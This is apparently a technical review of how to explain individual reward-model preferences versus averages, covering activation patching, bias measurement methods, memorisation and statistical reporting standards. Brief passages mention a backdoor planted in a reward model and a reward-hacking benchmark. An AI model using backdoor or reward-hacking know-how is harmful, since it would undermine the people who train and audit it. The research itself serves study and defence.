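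Features can reliably indicate a problem without causing it. For the Llama-based Skywork model, a classifier using differences in feature activations between the two answers distinguished paraphrased pairs from unaltered ones 94.6% of the time, compared with 50.9% for a classifier using raw activations. Suppressing the selected features removed the largest part of what distinguished the paraphrased pairs, but restored only 29.5% of the preferences that paraphrasing had reversed.

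The restoration rates don't exactly measure how often the features explain a single reversal. If suppressing the features doesn't restore the original preference, they may still have been one of several sufficient causes. If it does, general disturbance to the model may be responsible, since the same suppression also reversed between 4% and 25% of the correct preferences on unaltered pairs from the harmlessness dataset. A developer would need to check whether suppressing a random set of features of the same size also restores the preference.

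The researchers also trained a correction that gives every feature its own weight. It restored 81% to 100% of the preferences reversed by added phrases in the harmlessness comparisons. But it did worse than the fixed set on paraphrases in three of the four models, and it restored only 21% on the backdoor. Although this correction is more flexible, it uses the same weights for every pair, so it still isn't an individual explanation.

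### Memorised pairs and rare cases

A preference may also depend on whether the reward model saw that pair in training. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this by training the same 1-billion-parameter model separately on each of 25 subsets of a dataset. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from five. A pair's memorisation score is the average probability that the 20 models trained on it gave to the human's choice, minus the average from the other five.

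Verhoeven and colleagues computed scores for 57,900 pairs in one dataset and 137,000 in another. High-scoring pairs tended to be those where people rated one answer far above the other. The researchers consider this wasteful, since an ideal model would learn general rules for the easy cases and memorise the hard ones. Scores were also high when people had preferred a shorter answer or a refusal. The models tended to favour longer answers and compliance on unseen pairs, and they had to learn the exceptions one by one.

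These tendencies leave much of the variation unexplained. A model that predicted the memorisation score from a pair's properties explained 39% of the variance in the first dataset and 33% in the second. Some of the rest is noise, because only five models were trained without each pair. Verhoeven and colleagues describe their findings as associations, not causal estimates of how the models work internally.

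Each pair has its own score, but the score is averaged over models, so it doesn't show what any one network did with the pair. Verhoeven and colleagues also held out all of a person's comparisons together, so a high score may come partly from having seen other choices by the same person. Still, memorisation is a reason for caution about component studies that use training pairs. A component that matters on a training pair may be retrieving a stored exception, and it may do nothing comparable on a new pair.

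Liu (2025), in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, hypothesizes that reward models have separate circuits for rare kinds of preference, and that these circuits are unreliable because they get little training. The paper contains no experiments, and the hypothesis is based mainly on earlier work on how language models process rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits for copying rare and common tokens had different edges but performed the same function, which is some evidence against the analogy between rare words and rare preferences.

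Liu calls a circuit specialised if its average absolute activation is higher on rare inputs than on common ones by more than a threshold. A circuit could meet this definition by being very active on one rare pair in twenty and inactive on the other nineteen. Liu also proposes measuring the share of rare inputs that activate each circuit, which would reveal such a case, and using activation patching to check that the circuit affects the score. A proper test would patch the circuit on rare and common pairs one at a time and count how many preferences reverse in each group.

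## Does a bias measured over many answers explain one particular score?

Evidence that a reward model generally favours long answers does not show that one particular long answer scored well because it was long. A developer who uses this bias to explain a strange score, without looking inside the model, is drawing a conclusion about one answer from evidence about many. Explanations based on averages over components have the same problem.

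An attribute of an answer, such as its length, tone or confidence, is a behavioural cause of the answer's score if changing the attribute would change the score. Identifying a behavioural cause does not identify the mechanism, which is how the network computes the score from the text. For example, if adding a paragraph raises an answer's score by 2 points, the increase might come from one attention head, or from two heads that would each have been enough alone. Rescoring the edited answer gives the same result in both cases.

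Attributes such as length are also harder to alter than components. A researcher who replaces an activation specifies every number in the replacement, but there are many ways to make an answer longer, and most of them change other things about it too. The reward model can score any longer version exactly, but only after someone has written it.

### Rewriting an answer twice

The easiest way to measure a bias is to compare the average score of answers that have an attribute with that of answers that lack it. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) warn that this comparison mixes the attribute's effect with the effects of everything that tends to accompany it. If negative film reviews contain more typos than positive ones, a reward model that penalizes only typos will appear to penalize negativity.

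They instead define the effect through potential outcomes. Let $y(1)$ be a version of an answer with the attribute and $y(0)$ an otherwise identical version without it. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean of $r(x,y(1)) - r(x,y(0))$ over all answers. The effect on the treated (ATT) is the same mean over only the answers that have the attribute, and the effect on the untreated (ATU) is the mean over only those that lack it. The three can differ a lot. Suppose a quarter of the answers are long, shortening them would lower their scores by 2 points on average, and lengthening the others would raise theirs by 0.4. The ATE is then 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.8. A developer who wants to explain the score of a long answer should start from the ATT of 2, not the ATE of 0.8, though the ATT is still an average over all the long answers.

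To get the missing versions, Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to change one attribute and nothing else. GPT-4o made other changes anyway, and almost always corrected typos. RATE therefore has GPT-4o rewrite each answer and then rewrite the result back again. For an answer that has the attribute, the estimate is

$$\hat\delta_i = r\big(x_i, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0),1)\big) - r\big(x_i, \mathrm{Re}(y_i,0)\big),$$

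where $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ is a rewrite of $y$ that sets the attribute to $w$. Both texts in the comparison have been through GPT-4o, so both have their typos corrected. For an answer without the attribute, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it.

Reber and colleagues tested an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews starting with one. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, and the rewrite scored −5.6. A second rewrite, which started with a vowel again, also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, zero. Over the whole dataset, RATE's estimate stayed near zero however many typos they added, while the estimates from the two simpler methods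 moved further from zero.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right average under two assumptions. First, the side effects of a rewrite must follow the same distribution whether the rewrite adds the attribute or removes it. Second, the score must be the sum of two parts, one that depends on the attribute and whatever rewriting leaves unchanged, and one that depends on the side effects. The second assumption fails if, for example, the attribute is formality and the reward model penalises typos more heavily in formal answers than in casual ones.

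On real reward models, simple comparisons gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that much of the reported "length bias" may come from how people measured it. They also looked at a model from NCSOFT, which had tried to remove several biases, including length bias, from the open reward model FsfairX. By RATE's estimate, the improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and the new model may have started to penalise complex answers.

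### Errors that cancel only on average

Under the two assumptions, the estimate for a single answer is

$$\hat\delta_i = \delta_i + u_i - v_i,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the true effect, and $u_i$ and $v_i$ are what the side effects of the second and first rewrites add to the score. The difference $u_i - v_i$ averages zero over many answers, but nothing makes it zero for any one of them.

Suppose an attribute adds exactly 1 point to the preferred answer's score in each of 100 preference pairs, which raises every margin by 1. If rewriting adds an error of +3 on half of the pairs and −3 on the other half, the estimates are +4 and −2. Their mean is 1, which is correct, but all 100 individual estimates are wrong, and 50 of them wrongly suggest that the attribute lowers the margin.

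Rewriting the same answer many times would improve the estimate for that answer, because the proof holds for a fixed answer as well as for a dataset. With 25 independent double rewrites of each answer, the share of pairs with the wrong sign would fall from 50% to about 5%. A larger dataset wouldn't improve any single estimate.

Reber and colleagues report the reward model ArmoRM's scores for eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a dataset of long-form answers to questions. When they compared each original with one rewrite, the longer text scored higher all eight times, by 0.019 on average. When they compared the two rewrites, the longer one scored higher five times and lower three times, and the average difference was only 0.002. With one double rewrite per answer, we can't tell whether ArmoRM actually penalises length on those three answers or whether side effects of rewriting outweighed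 a small positive effect of length.

Repeating the procedure doesn't help if the rewriter makes the same kind of mistake every time. One answer, about treatments for anxiety, scored 0.164. When asked to make it less helpful, GPT-4o reduced it to "There are pills and talking", which scored 0.047. GPT-4o was then asked to make that version helpful again, but it replied with a request for more details from the user, and this reply scored 0.040. RATE's estimate for this answer is therefore −0.007, as if helpfulness slightly lowered the score. The first rewrite deleted information that the second could not restore, so the side effects depended on the direction of the rewrite, contrary to the first assumption. The drop from 0.164 to 0.047 is probably the better estimate here.

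### From single pairs to a ranking of attributes

RATE measures averages, whereas Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, start with one preference pair and try to reverse the preference. They list 15 attributes, such as clarity, correctness, harmlessness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o finds the relevant words in the two answers, then edits around those words to make the preferred answer worse in that respect and, separately, the other answer better. This produces 30 new comparisons for each pair.

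An edit is a counterfactual if it reverses the preference and a semifactual if it doesn't. In one example, the model compares two answers to a user who wants advice about school exams. Making the preferred answer vaguer, and therefore less helpful, lowers its score but leaves it ahead. Changing it to encourage cheating, which makes it more harmful, puts it behind.

To describe a reward model as a whole, Jiang and colleagues calculate how often the edits for each attribute reverse a preference. They tested three fairly small reward models on up to 500 pairs from each of three datasets. This flip rate, like the count of preferences reversed by removing a component, depends on margins as well as effects. An attribute with the same effect everywhere would therefore look more important on a dataset with more small-margin pairs. The method also uses each edit only once and doesn't correct for side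 effects.

To find pairs that illustrate the general pattern, Jiang and colleagues then rank the 15 attributes on each pair by how far the edits moved the score. They use Kendall's τ, a rank correlation between −1 and 1, to compare this ranking with the one based on flip rates. The pairs with the highest correlation serve as "representative" examples, but the word is misleading because these are the pairs that agree best with the average. Even if the rankings on single pairs were random, the best of 300 would probably have a correlation above 0.5. The distribution of the correlation over all pairs would show how well the average describes a typical pair.

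Even the best match for one model had exceptions. In that example, the preferred answer declined to help with betting on dog fights. Making this answer more harmful lowered its score, as expected, but making it disrespectful or factually wrong raised its score. Adding advice on how to spot a winning dog also raised the other answer's score, in one case above the preferred answer's.

A second example shows that two models can share a preference for different reasons. Both preferred an answer that refused to reveal who owned a phone number. In one model, the five edits that lowered the score most all reversed the preference, including edits to tone and assertiveness. In the other, only the edits to sensitivity and informativeness did. Jiang and colleagues reasonably trust the second model's preference more, and they could not have distinguished the two models using only the original scores.

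### Testing a proposed cause on its own pair

A fixed list of attributes may not include the one that affected a particular score. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to read a preference pair and propose free-text causes, such as "Restates the original equation before solving it". It tests each proposed cause on the same pair with two rewrites. If the cause is correct, adding the behaviour to the lower-scored answer should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scored answer should lower its score.

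They first trained this explainer to imitate proposals from GPT-4o, then trained it further to favour proposals that had passed both tests. For the final evaluation, each method proposed three causes for each of 300 unseen pairs. The results for FsfairX, using the version of the explainer that did best on it, were:

| Method | Passes when added | Passes when removed | Passes both | Identifies the preferred answer |
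|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | 27.44% | 28.33% | 21.05% | 74.47% |
| GPT-4o | 45.64% | 43.51% | 35.57% | 74.56% |
| RewardExplainer | 65.33% | 58.55% | 48.44% | 91.56% |

Training on test results helped, but only 436 of the best explainer's 900 proposals (48.44%) passed every test on the pairs they were meant to explain.

The last column comes from a different test, in which a language model saw one proposed cause and both answers, then chose the answer that fitted the cause better. It chose the one the reward model preferred 91.56% of the time. This suggests that most proposals describe a real difference between the two answers, but many of those differences don't move the score in the expected direction when edited. A plausible description of how the preferred answer differs is therefore weak evidence about why the reward model preferred it.

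Both tests are easy to pass, because any change in the right direction counts. He et al. give an example in which a user asks why waves are always on land. The preferred answer scored 4.625 and the other −4.156, a margin of 8.78. The proposed cause was that the preferred answer invited the user to specify a type of wave. Removing the invitation lowered that answer's score by 0.31, less than 4% of the margin. Adding an invitation to the other answer raised its score by 2.47, but the same edit deleted an odd question about water waves on the moon, which may account for some of the gain.

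He and colleagues had two language models rate how well the edits in 50 pairs changed only the intended behaviour, and the averages were above 9 out of 10. This makes large side effects less likely, but it doesn't show how often an edit to an irrelevant behaviour would pass. If such edits moved scores up or down at random, a quarter of irrelevant proposals would pass both tests. Running the same tests with irrelevant behaviours would measure that rate directly.

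He and colleagues also generalise from single pairs. For another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, they collected the proposals for 100 new pairs, grouped similar ones with a clustering algorithm, and had language models merge and summarise the groups into 15 global patterns. They don't report testing these patterns on single pairs afterwards, or describe removing proposals that had failed.

Some of the patterns conflict. One is that the reward model favours plain answers with little unnecessary commentary, and another is that it favours answers that go beyond the question to add background and wider implications. Both may be true of different pairs. But a developer who consulted the list after seeing a score could find a pattern to fit the result whether the shorter or the longer answer won, so the list doesn't explain a preference until somebody tests the relevant pattern on that pair.

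Their search for harmful biases was stricter. They started from 50 pairs and kept a proposed bias only if the reward model's preference differed from the human judge's and the proposal had passed both tests on the pair it came from. They then used a language model to merge the remaining proposals into six biases, including padding and overly polished language. Training RM-Mistral-7B on examples that targeted these biases raised its accuracy on a reward hacking benchmark from 70.2% to 78.7%, compared with 76.2% for the same amount of ordinary training data. The six biases therefore seem to matter on average, but only the original proposals were tested on single pairs, not the merged descriptions.

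### Real biases that vanish or reverse

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured several biases in five reward models. To study length, they paired correct and incorrect answers to school mathematics questions, then had a language model expand each correct answer from about 171 words to 477. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct answer to the incorrect one:

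| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

Only DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, is biased towards long answers. The other four did worse when the correct answer was verbose. Fein and colleagues suggest that the developers of those four models overcorrected when they tried to remove length bias. Someone who attributed a high score from one of the four to "the well-known length bias" could be wrong about the direction of the model's overall bias.

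Knowing the direction of a model's bias still doesn't show whether that bias caused a particular error. AllenAI-Llama-8B ranked the correct answer below the incorrect one on 43.8% of questions when the correct answer was verbose, and on 18.8% when it was concise. By Tian and Pearl's bounds, verbosity was necessary for between 57% and 100% of the errors on verbose answers. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the range is 23% to 100%, so when that model ranks a verbose correct answer too low, it may well have made the same mistake with the concise version. Fein and colleagues scored both versions of every answer, so for their questions a count could replace these ranges.

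Their test of hedging avoids the problem of imperfect rewrites by putting a fixed phrase ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think") in front of an answer. When an answer is wrong, a good reward model should prefer the hedged version. All five models usually preferred the plain one, but the strength of this bias depended heavily on the questions. AllenAI-Llama-8B chose the hedged wrong answer on 5.6% of mathematics questions, 8.5% of a mixed set of tasks called BigBench, and 28.3% of exam questions from the benchmark MMLU. On PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong answers, it chose the hedged answer 62.6% of the time. The four figures average 26%, which suggests a clear bias against hedging, but the model showed the opposite preference on most PlausibleQA questions.

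The effect also depended on whether the model ranked the answers correctly without any hedging. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the plain correct answer to the hedged one 84.6% of the time on PlausibleQA questions it had ranked correctly, but only 23.5% of the time on questions it had got wrong. A developer who knows which group a question belongs to can guess the direction of the effect much more accurately.

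A real bias can also leave most preferences unchanged. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. Skywork-Qwen-8B then preferred the suggested answer on 23.7% of its questions. This rate was the lowest of the five models and still far too high, but the model did not switch to the suggested answer on the other 76.3%.

Correcting an average bias can create the opposite bias within single prompts. Fein and colleagues tested an earlier method, by Huang and colleagues, that removes the overall relation between length and reward. When prompts were pooled, the method reduced the average strength of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But using a reward model to pick the best of 64 answers means comparing answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B,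 the average correlation within a prompt went from +0.088 to −0.228. As with the ecological fallacy, the relation in the pooled data did not reliably indicate the relation within each group.

Fein and colleagues' own correction connects an attribute to the inside of the network. They average the final activation vectors of verbose answers, subtract the average for concise ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$, which they remove from the final vector $h$ before the model computes the score. In a reward model with a linear head, the removal lowers the margin of pair $i$ by exactly

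$$(w^\top p)\; p^\top\big[h(x_i,y_i^+) - h(x_i,y_i^-)\big].$$

The direction $p$ comes from an average over many answers, but this number is specific to one pair, and it is zero if both answers lie equally far along $p$. It still doesn't show how the network computed the length, and Fein and colleagues call their method "mechanistic" only in the narrow sense that removing a direction changes the reward. Also, $p$ may not represent length on every pair. Fein and colleagues built it from mathematics answers and constructed a new direction for their tests of best-of-64 selection on open-ended prompts.

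In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used a language model to propose possible biases and refine them over several rounds. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favours answers with redundant spacing and answers with hallucinated (invented) content. These are tendencies across many answers. If neither answer in a particular pair has extra spaces, spacing can't explain the preference, however strong the bias is overall. If only the preferred answer has them, a developer can test whether the spaces mattered by deleting them with a short program and scoring the answer again. This avoids the unintended changes a language model might make when editing the answer. Hallucinated content is harder to test, because deleting an invented claim also makes the answer shorter and less detailed.

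## How should results from many preference pairs be reported?

Researchers who publish measurements over many preference pairs should say whether they are meant to predict what training against the reward model will reinforce or to explain individual scores, because the same numbers can be enough for one purpose and nearly worthless for the other. Developers need the prediction before they train a language model against the reward model, and they need the explanation when somebody disputes a particular score.

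### Causes of cases and causes of rates

Epidemiologists face a similar choice. In a 1985 article, "Sick individuals and sick populations", Geoffrey Rose distinguished why a particular person falls ill from why an illness is more common in one population than in another. He argued that individual cases and population rates have different determinants, as Dockweiler, Westfeld and Schulenkorf (2026) recount in *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention*.

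Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2019), in *Educational note*, use phenylketonuria to show how much the individual and population answers can differ. The disease causes intellectual disability in people who have certain gene variants and eat a diet high in phenylalanine, an amino acid. Almost everyone eats such a diet, so diet explains almost none of the variation in who gets the disease. Yet diet is a cause of every case, and changing it prevents the disease. Similarly, component B in the 100-pair example has an effect of +0.5 on every pair, so it is part of the explanation of each margin but can't explain why one margin is larger than another.

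When a model is trained against a reward model, the training algorithm adds up small adjustments from many answers, so a small bonus that one kind of answer always gets may matter as much as a large bonus that it rarely gets. For example, removing B reverses none of the 100 preferences, but it lowers the average margin exactly as much as removing C, which reverses five. Rose noticed something comparable in medicine and called it the prevention paradox, in which a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer "little to each participating individual" (quoted in *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine*).

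For training, the relevant population is the set of answers the language model writes, which keeps changing as the model learns. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, warn that if developers edit a reward model, training may lead the language model to answers on which the edit fails. They acknowledge that this is speculation, but it is still a good reason to report rare failures alongside averages, even when nobody plans to explain individual scores.

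### Four levels of claim

Joshi and colleagues end their paper with a checklist. Researchers should name the quantity they measured, compare the strength of the evidence with the strength of the claim, list the alternatives they have not ruled out, and state where the result stops applying. In their pilot study, claims in abstracts went beyond the evidence about as often as claims elsewhere (53.3% and 52.9%), so a lack of space probably doesn't explain the overstatement. But a language model assigned those labels, and when seven models labelled the same 186 claims with a fixed prompt, the share labelled too strong ranged from 34% to 66%. Deciding whether a verb such as "encodes" makes a causal claim evidently takes a lot of interpretation.

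It is easier to decide how many pairs a claim covers:

| Level | Example | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average over a stated distribution | "Removing C lowers the margin by 0.5 on average." | Average margins with and without C on random samples of pairs, and an interval for the difference |
| Share of pairs | "Removing C reverses 5% of preferences." | Both runs on the same randomly sampled pairs, a count, and an interval |
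| Named subgroup | "Removing C reverses most preferences where only the preferred answer cites a source." | Both runs on new pairs inside and outside the subgroup, chosen after fixing its definition |
| This pair | "C was necessary for the preference on pair 17." | Both runs on pair 17, with the replacement activation stated |

These four levels follow from the definitions of average and individual effects and from the bounds on what two success rates can establish, but no source sets them out as a standard. Separate samples, one with the component intact and one with it replaced, are enough to estimate an average effect, but they give only bounds on the share of preferences that reverse.

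A claim about one pair takes the fewest runs but doesn't support conclusions about any other pair. If replacing C leaves the preference on pair 17 unchanged, the developer can say only that C was not necessary by itself. The next step is then joint ablation.

### Sampling, intervention and aggregation

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) recommends evaluating a method on random or complete slices of a dataset and reporting the cases where it fails. Researchers should also describe any filtering of preference pairs. If they kept only the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly, their results don't cover its errors, which developers often want explained. They should also give the number of pairs behind every figure, since a study of several hundred pairs may include patching results from only a few.

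A description of the intervention should include the replacement activation, the tokens it covered, anything held fixed, and a control. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) studied a group of attention heads in the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that matter for arithmetic with clock times. Removing the heads damaged the model's answers, and restoring the leading head's activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then copied that head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209. In the control, copying an activation from a prompt that required the same computation as the target raised it by 1.338, so the head was carrying something much broader than the instruction to add. Without the control, the first result would have looked like evidence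 that the head carried that specific instruction.

A similar control for a reward model would replace a component's activation with its value from an unrelated answer of similar length. If this lowers the margin as much as using the value from the other answer in the pair, the effect isn't specific to the difference between the two answers. Quirke also patches prompts with their own activations, which should change nothing. This check takes little compute and catches programming errors.

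Researchers should then state how they combined the effects, including whether they took absolute values before or after averaging and how they chose which components to keep. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right, and that their results could not be compared because their methods differed.

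Lin and Liu (2026) propose a broader rule in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. Under this rule, researchers should state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. In the main text, they should list their assumptions, test each core assumption or say what would count against it, and explain how their conclusions would change if it failed. For activation patching, one such assumption is that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway. A large effect can't rule out that it did.

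None of the ten papers that Lin and Liu examined had a section on such assumptions. They report the same result for another 30 papers, but the coders of those papers saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, so they were unlikely to find such a section even if there was one. The proposal is sensible however many papers already have one. It is also easier to follow for claims about single pairs. Someone who claims only that replacing C's activation reverses pair 17 doesn't have to assume that C belongs to a complete circuit.

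### The curves behind an average

A standard deviation indicates that effects vary, but a plot can show how. Statisticians developed a useful one, the individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot, for models that predict a number from a table of data. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced it. The plot has a separate line for each row of the table, showing how the prediction for that row changes as one input variable changes. The average of these lines is the curve in the older partial dependence plot.

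They demonstrate the difference with 1,000 artificial observations from the formula

$$Y = 0.2X_1 - 5X_2 + 10X_2\,\mathbf{1}[X_3 \ge 0] + \varepsilon,$$

where each $X$ is a random number between −1 and 1, $\varepsilon$ is noise, and the bracketed term is 1 when $X_3$ is at least zero and 0 otherwise. When $X_3$ is negative, $Y$ falls by 5 for each unit of $X_2$. Otherwise it rises by 5. The two cases are equally common, so the average slope is zero and the partial dependence plot is almost flat. The ICE plot shows two sets of lines crossing in an X. Component A would be just as invisible in an average.

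To draw such a plot for a component, a researcher can replace its activation gradually:

$$m_i(\lambda) = m_i\big[\mathrm{do}\big(A_k = (1-\lambda)\,A_k^{(i)} + \lambda\,\tilde A_k\big)\big], \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

Here $A_k^{(i)}$ is the component's original activation on pair $i$ and $\tilde A_k$ is the replacement. Each pair gets one line, from its margin $m_i$ to $m_i - e_k(i)$, and a line that crosses zero shows a reversed preference. For component C, 95 lines would stay at 3 and five would drop to −7, while the average would fall only from 3 to 2.5. The intermediate activations may be unlike any the network produces naturally, so the endpoints are more trustworthy than the path between them.

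Real margins differ, so the lines start at different heights and variation in their slopes is hard to see. Goldstein and colleagues solve this by shifting every line to start from the same point. The shifted plot makes effects easier to compare but no longer shows which preferences reverse, so a paper on preference pairs may need both versions. Goldstein and colleagues also colour the lines by a second variable. In data on house prices around Boston, the average predicted price hardly changed with home age. Colouring the lines by number of rooms showed that predicted prices tended to rise with age in areas where homes had more rooms and to fall where they had fewer. Colouring the lines for preference pairs by prompt category or answer length could similarly suggest subgroups to test.

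*VINE* (2019) points out that ICE plots become unreadable with many lines. With thousands of pairs, researchers could plot a random hundred and add the most extreme ones in another colour.

### How often preferences reverse

Quirke counts a transfer as successful only if it changes which answer the model ranks first, because an activation can shift probabilities without changing the top answer. The corresponding measure for a reward model is the share of preferences reversed.

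For component C the share is 5%, which is exact for those 100 pairs and that replacement. An interval is necessary when the pairs are a random sample and the claim is about the distribution they came from. The familiar method, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives 0.7% to 9.3%. If no preferences had reversed, it would give an interval from 0% to 0%, as if 100 pairs had proved that reversals never happen. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this method for fewer than a few hundred data points and recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

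$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

With $\hat p = 0.05$ and $n = 100$, the Wilson interval is about 2% to 11%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which Quirke uses for some experiments, is nearly the same.

When no pairs reverse, a simpler calculation gives an upper limit on the reversal rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no reversals in $n$ independent pairs is $(1-p)^n$. This chance is 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so 100 pairs without a reversal are still compatible with a rate of about 3%. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials with more than 30 participants in which nobody had a particular side effect, and warns that zero observed cases don't establish that a drug is safe. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings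 of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 50 of the 100 pairs concern safety and none reverse, the rate among safety pairs could be as high as 6%.

All these intervals assume that the pairs are independent. Ten pairs built from one prompt provide less information than ten pairs built from different prompts, so the correct interval is wider.

### Subgroups and worst cases

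After finding the five pairs that C affects, a researcher will naturally look for an attribute they share, but a search over many attributes can easily find one by chance. Suppose the researcher checks 40 unrelated attributes, each present in half of the 100 pairs. The chance that a given attribute is present in all five pairs is about 3%, but the chance that at least one of the 40 is present in all five is about 68%. Researchers should therefore report how many attributes they checked and test the one they found on pairs not used in the search.

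Averages can also hide severe failures. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested three published circuits by pairing each of 1,000 ordinary inputs with each of 1,000 alternative inputs, which supplied the replacement activations. For each of the million pairs, they measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's, which is zero when the two probability distributions are identical. For the IOI circuit, the mean divergence was 5.15 and the largest was 14.64. Many of its worst failures involved a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suspect that other parts of the model become active in romantic contexts. Their alternative inputs varied more than those used to find the circuit, which made the test harsher, but the sentences were ordinary.

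They recommend reporting the maximum and the high percentiles along with the mean, and calculate how many samples this takes. The chance that all $n$ samples fall below the true 95th percentile is $0.95^n$, which drops below 5% at $n = 59$. With 59 samples, we can be 95% confident that the largest value is at least as high as the 95th percentile. The same confidence for the 99th percentile requires 299 samples. With 100 pairs, we can be this confident only of reaching the 97th percentile, so the largest effect in the sample may be far below the largest effect in the whole distribution.

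The worst cases worth listing are the preference pairs with the largest effect, those whose effect has the opposite sign to the average, and those where a circuit's margin is furthest from the full model's. Researchers should publish the texts of these pairs, since no one could have discovered the kisses and necklaces from a number alone.

### Stable circuits and single pairs

Méloux and colleagues make three recommendations for circuit studies:

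- Find a circuit on each of at least 100 bootstrap datasets, and report the average overlap between circuits and how much their error varies.
- Report and justify the settings of the method, and disclose when a result appears only under particular settings.
- Vary the intervention and report how the circuit changes.

They followed their own last recommendation by adding random noise of different strengths to the inputs of GPT-2 small. Different strengths produced different circuits, and the overlap between circuits varied most at a strength of about 0.2.

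Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average Jaccard overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Two circuits of 20 edges each would then share about 18. This threshold is demanding by current standards, since only one of the eight bootstrap overlaps they list reaches it, that of GPT-2 small's one-edge agreement circuit. They ask for wider discussion before anyone adopts the threshold as a rule.

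A circuit could pass this test and still misdescribe most pairs, because a larger dataset makes the average more precise without making the individual effects more alike. In 100 pairs, C's average effect of 0.5 has a bootstrap interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.0. In 10,000 pairs with the same mix of effects, the interval would shrink to about 0.46 to 0.54, but C would still have no effect on 95% of the pairs. If the selection rule kept components with an average effect above 0.4, C would appear in practically every circuit resampled from the larger dataset.

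### A model report for component C

A complete report on one component can fit in a short table. In the one below, the details about citations and the follow-up experiment are invented, as is C. The last column gives the source of each standard, or "derived" where the standard follows from the reasoning above.

| Item | Report | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 100, drawn at random from a named benchmark without filtering | Lan and colleagues |
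| Intervention | C's activation replaced with its value from the other answer; zeros gave the same five reversals; C's own activation changed nothing | Méloux and colleagues; Quirke |
| Aggregation | Signed mean effect of 0.5 (bootstrap interval 0.1 to 1.0) | Méloux and colleagues |
| Spread and sign | Standard deviation 2.2; +10 on five pairs, 0 on 95, negative on none; ICE plot attached | Goldstein and colleagues for the plot; the rest derived |
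| Preferences reversed | 5 of 100 (2% to 11%) | Quirke; *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* for the interval |
| Subgroup | In all five, only the preferred answer cited a source; 40 attributes checked. On new pairs, 48 of 60 with this attribute reversed (68% to 88%), and 0 of 300 without it (at most about 1%) | Derived |
| Worst cases | Five listed pairs whose margin went from 3 to −7, with full texts | Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso |

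A reader can use this report to estimate the chance that C was necessary for the preference in a new pair. If the reader knows only that the pair came from the same benchmark, the chance is probably between 2% and 11%. If the reader also knows that only the preferred answer cites a source, the chance is probably between 68% and 88%. A reader with access to the model can rerun the pair to find out whether C was necessary.

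### Cost and noisy estimates

Measuring every component exactly often takes too much computation. According to Méloux and colleagues, it requires two runs of the network for each edge and each input. For the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, 100 inputs would take about 6.4 million runs.

But researchers don't need exact effects for components that their paper never mentions. They can rank all the components with a fast method, then patch only the top-ranked ones exactly. At the speed Nadaf reports, noising ten of a reward model's 64 sublayers on 100 pairs would take about eight hours instead of 50. The fast ranking should use the largest effects as well as the mean, or it will discard components like C that matter on only a few pairs.

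Publishing the results costs almost nothing. Even 32,000 edge scores for each of 100 pairs would fit in a file of about 13 megabytes.

When exact patching is out of reach, researchers have only noisy estimates for each pair. Statisticians often improve such estimates by shrinkage, which moves each one towards the group mean. If the true effects have mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$, and the errors are unbiased with variance $s^2$, the shrunken estimate is

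$$\tilde e_k(i) = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\,\big(\hat e_k(i) - \mu\big).$$
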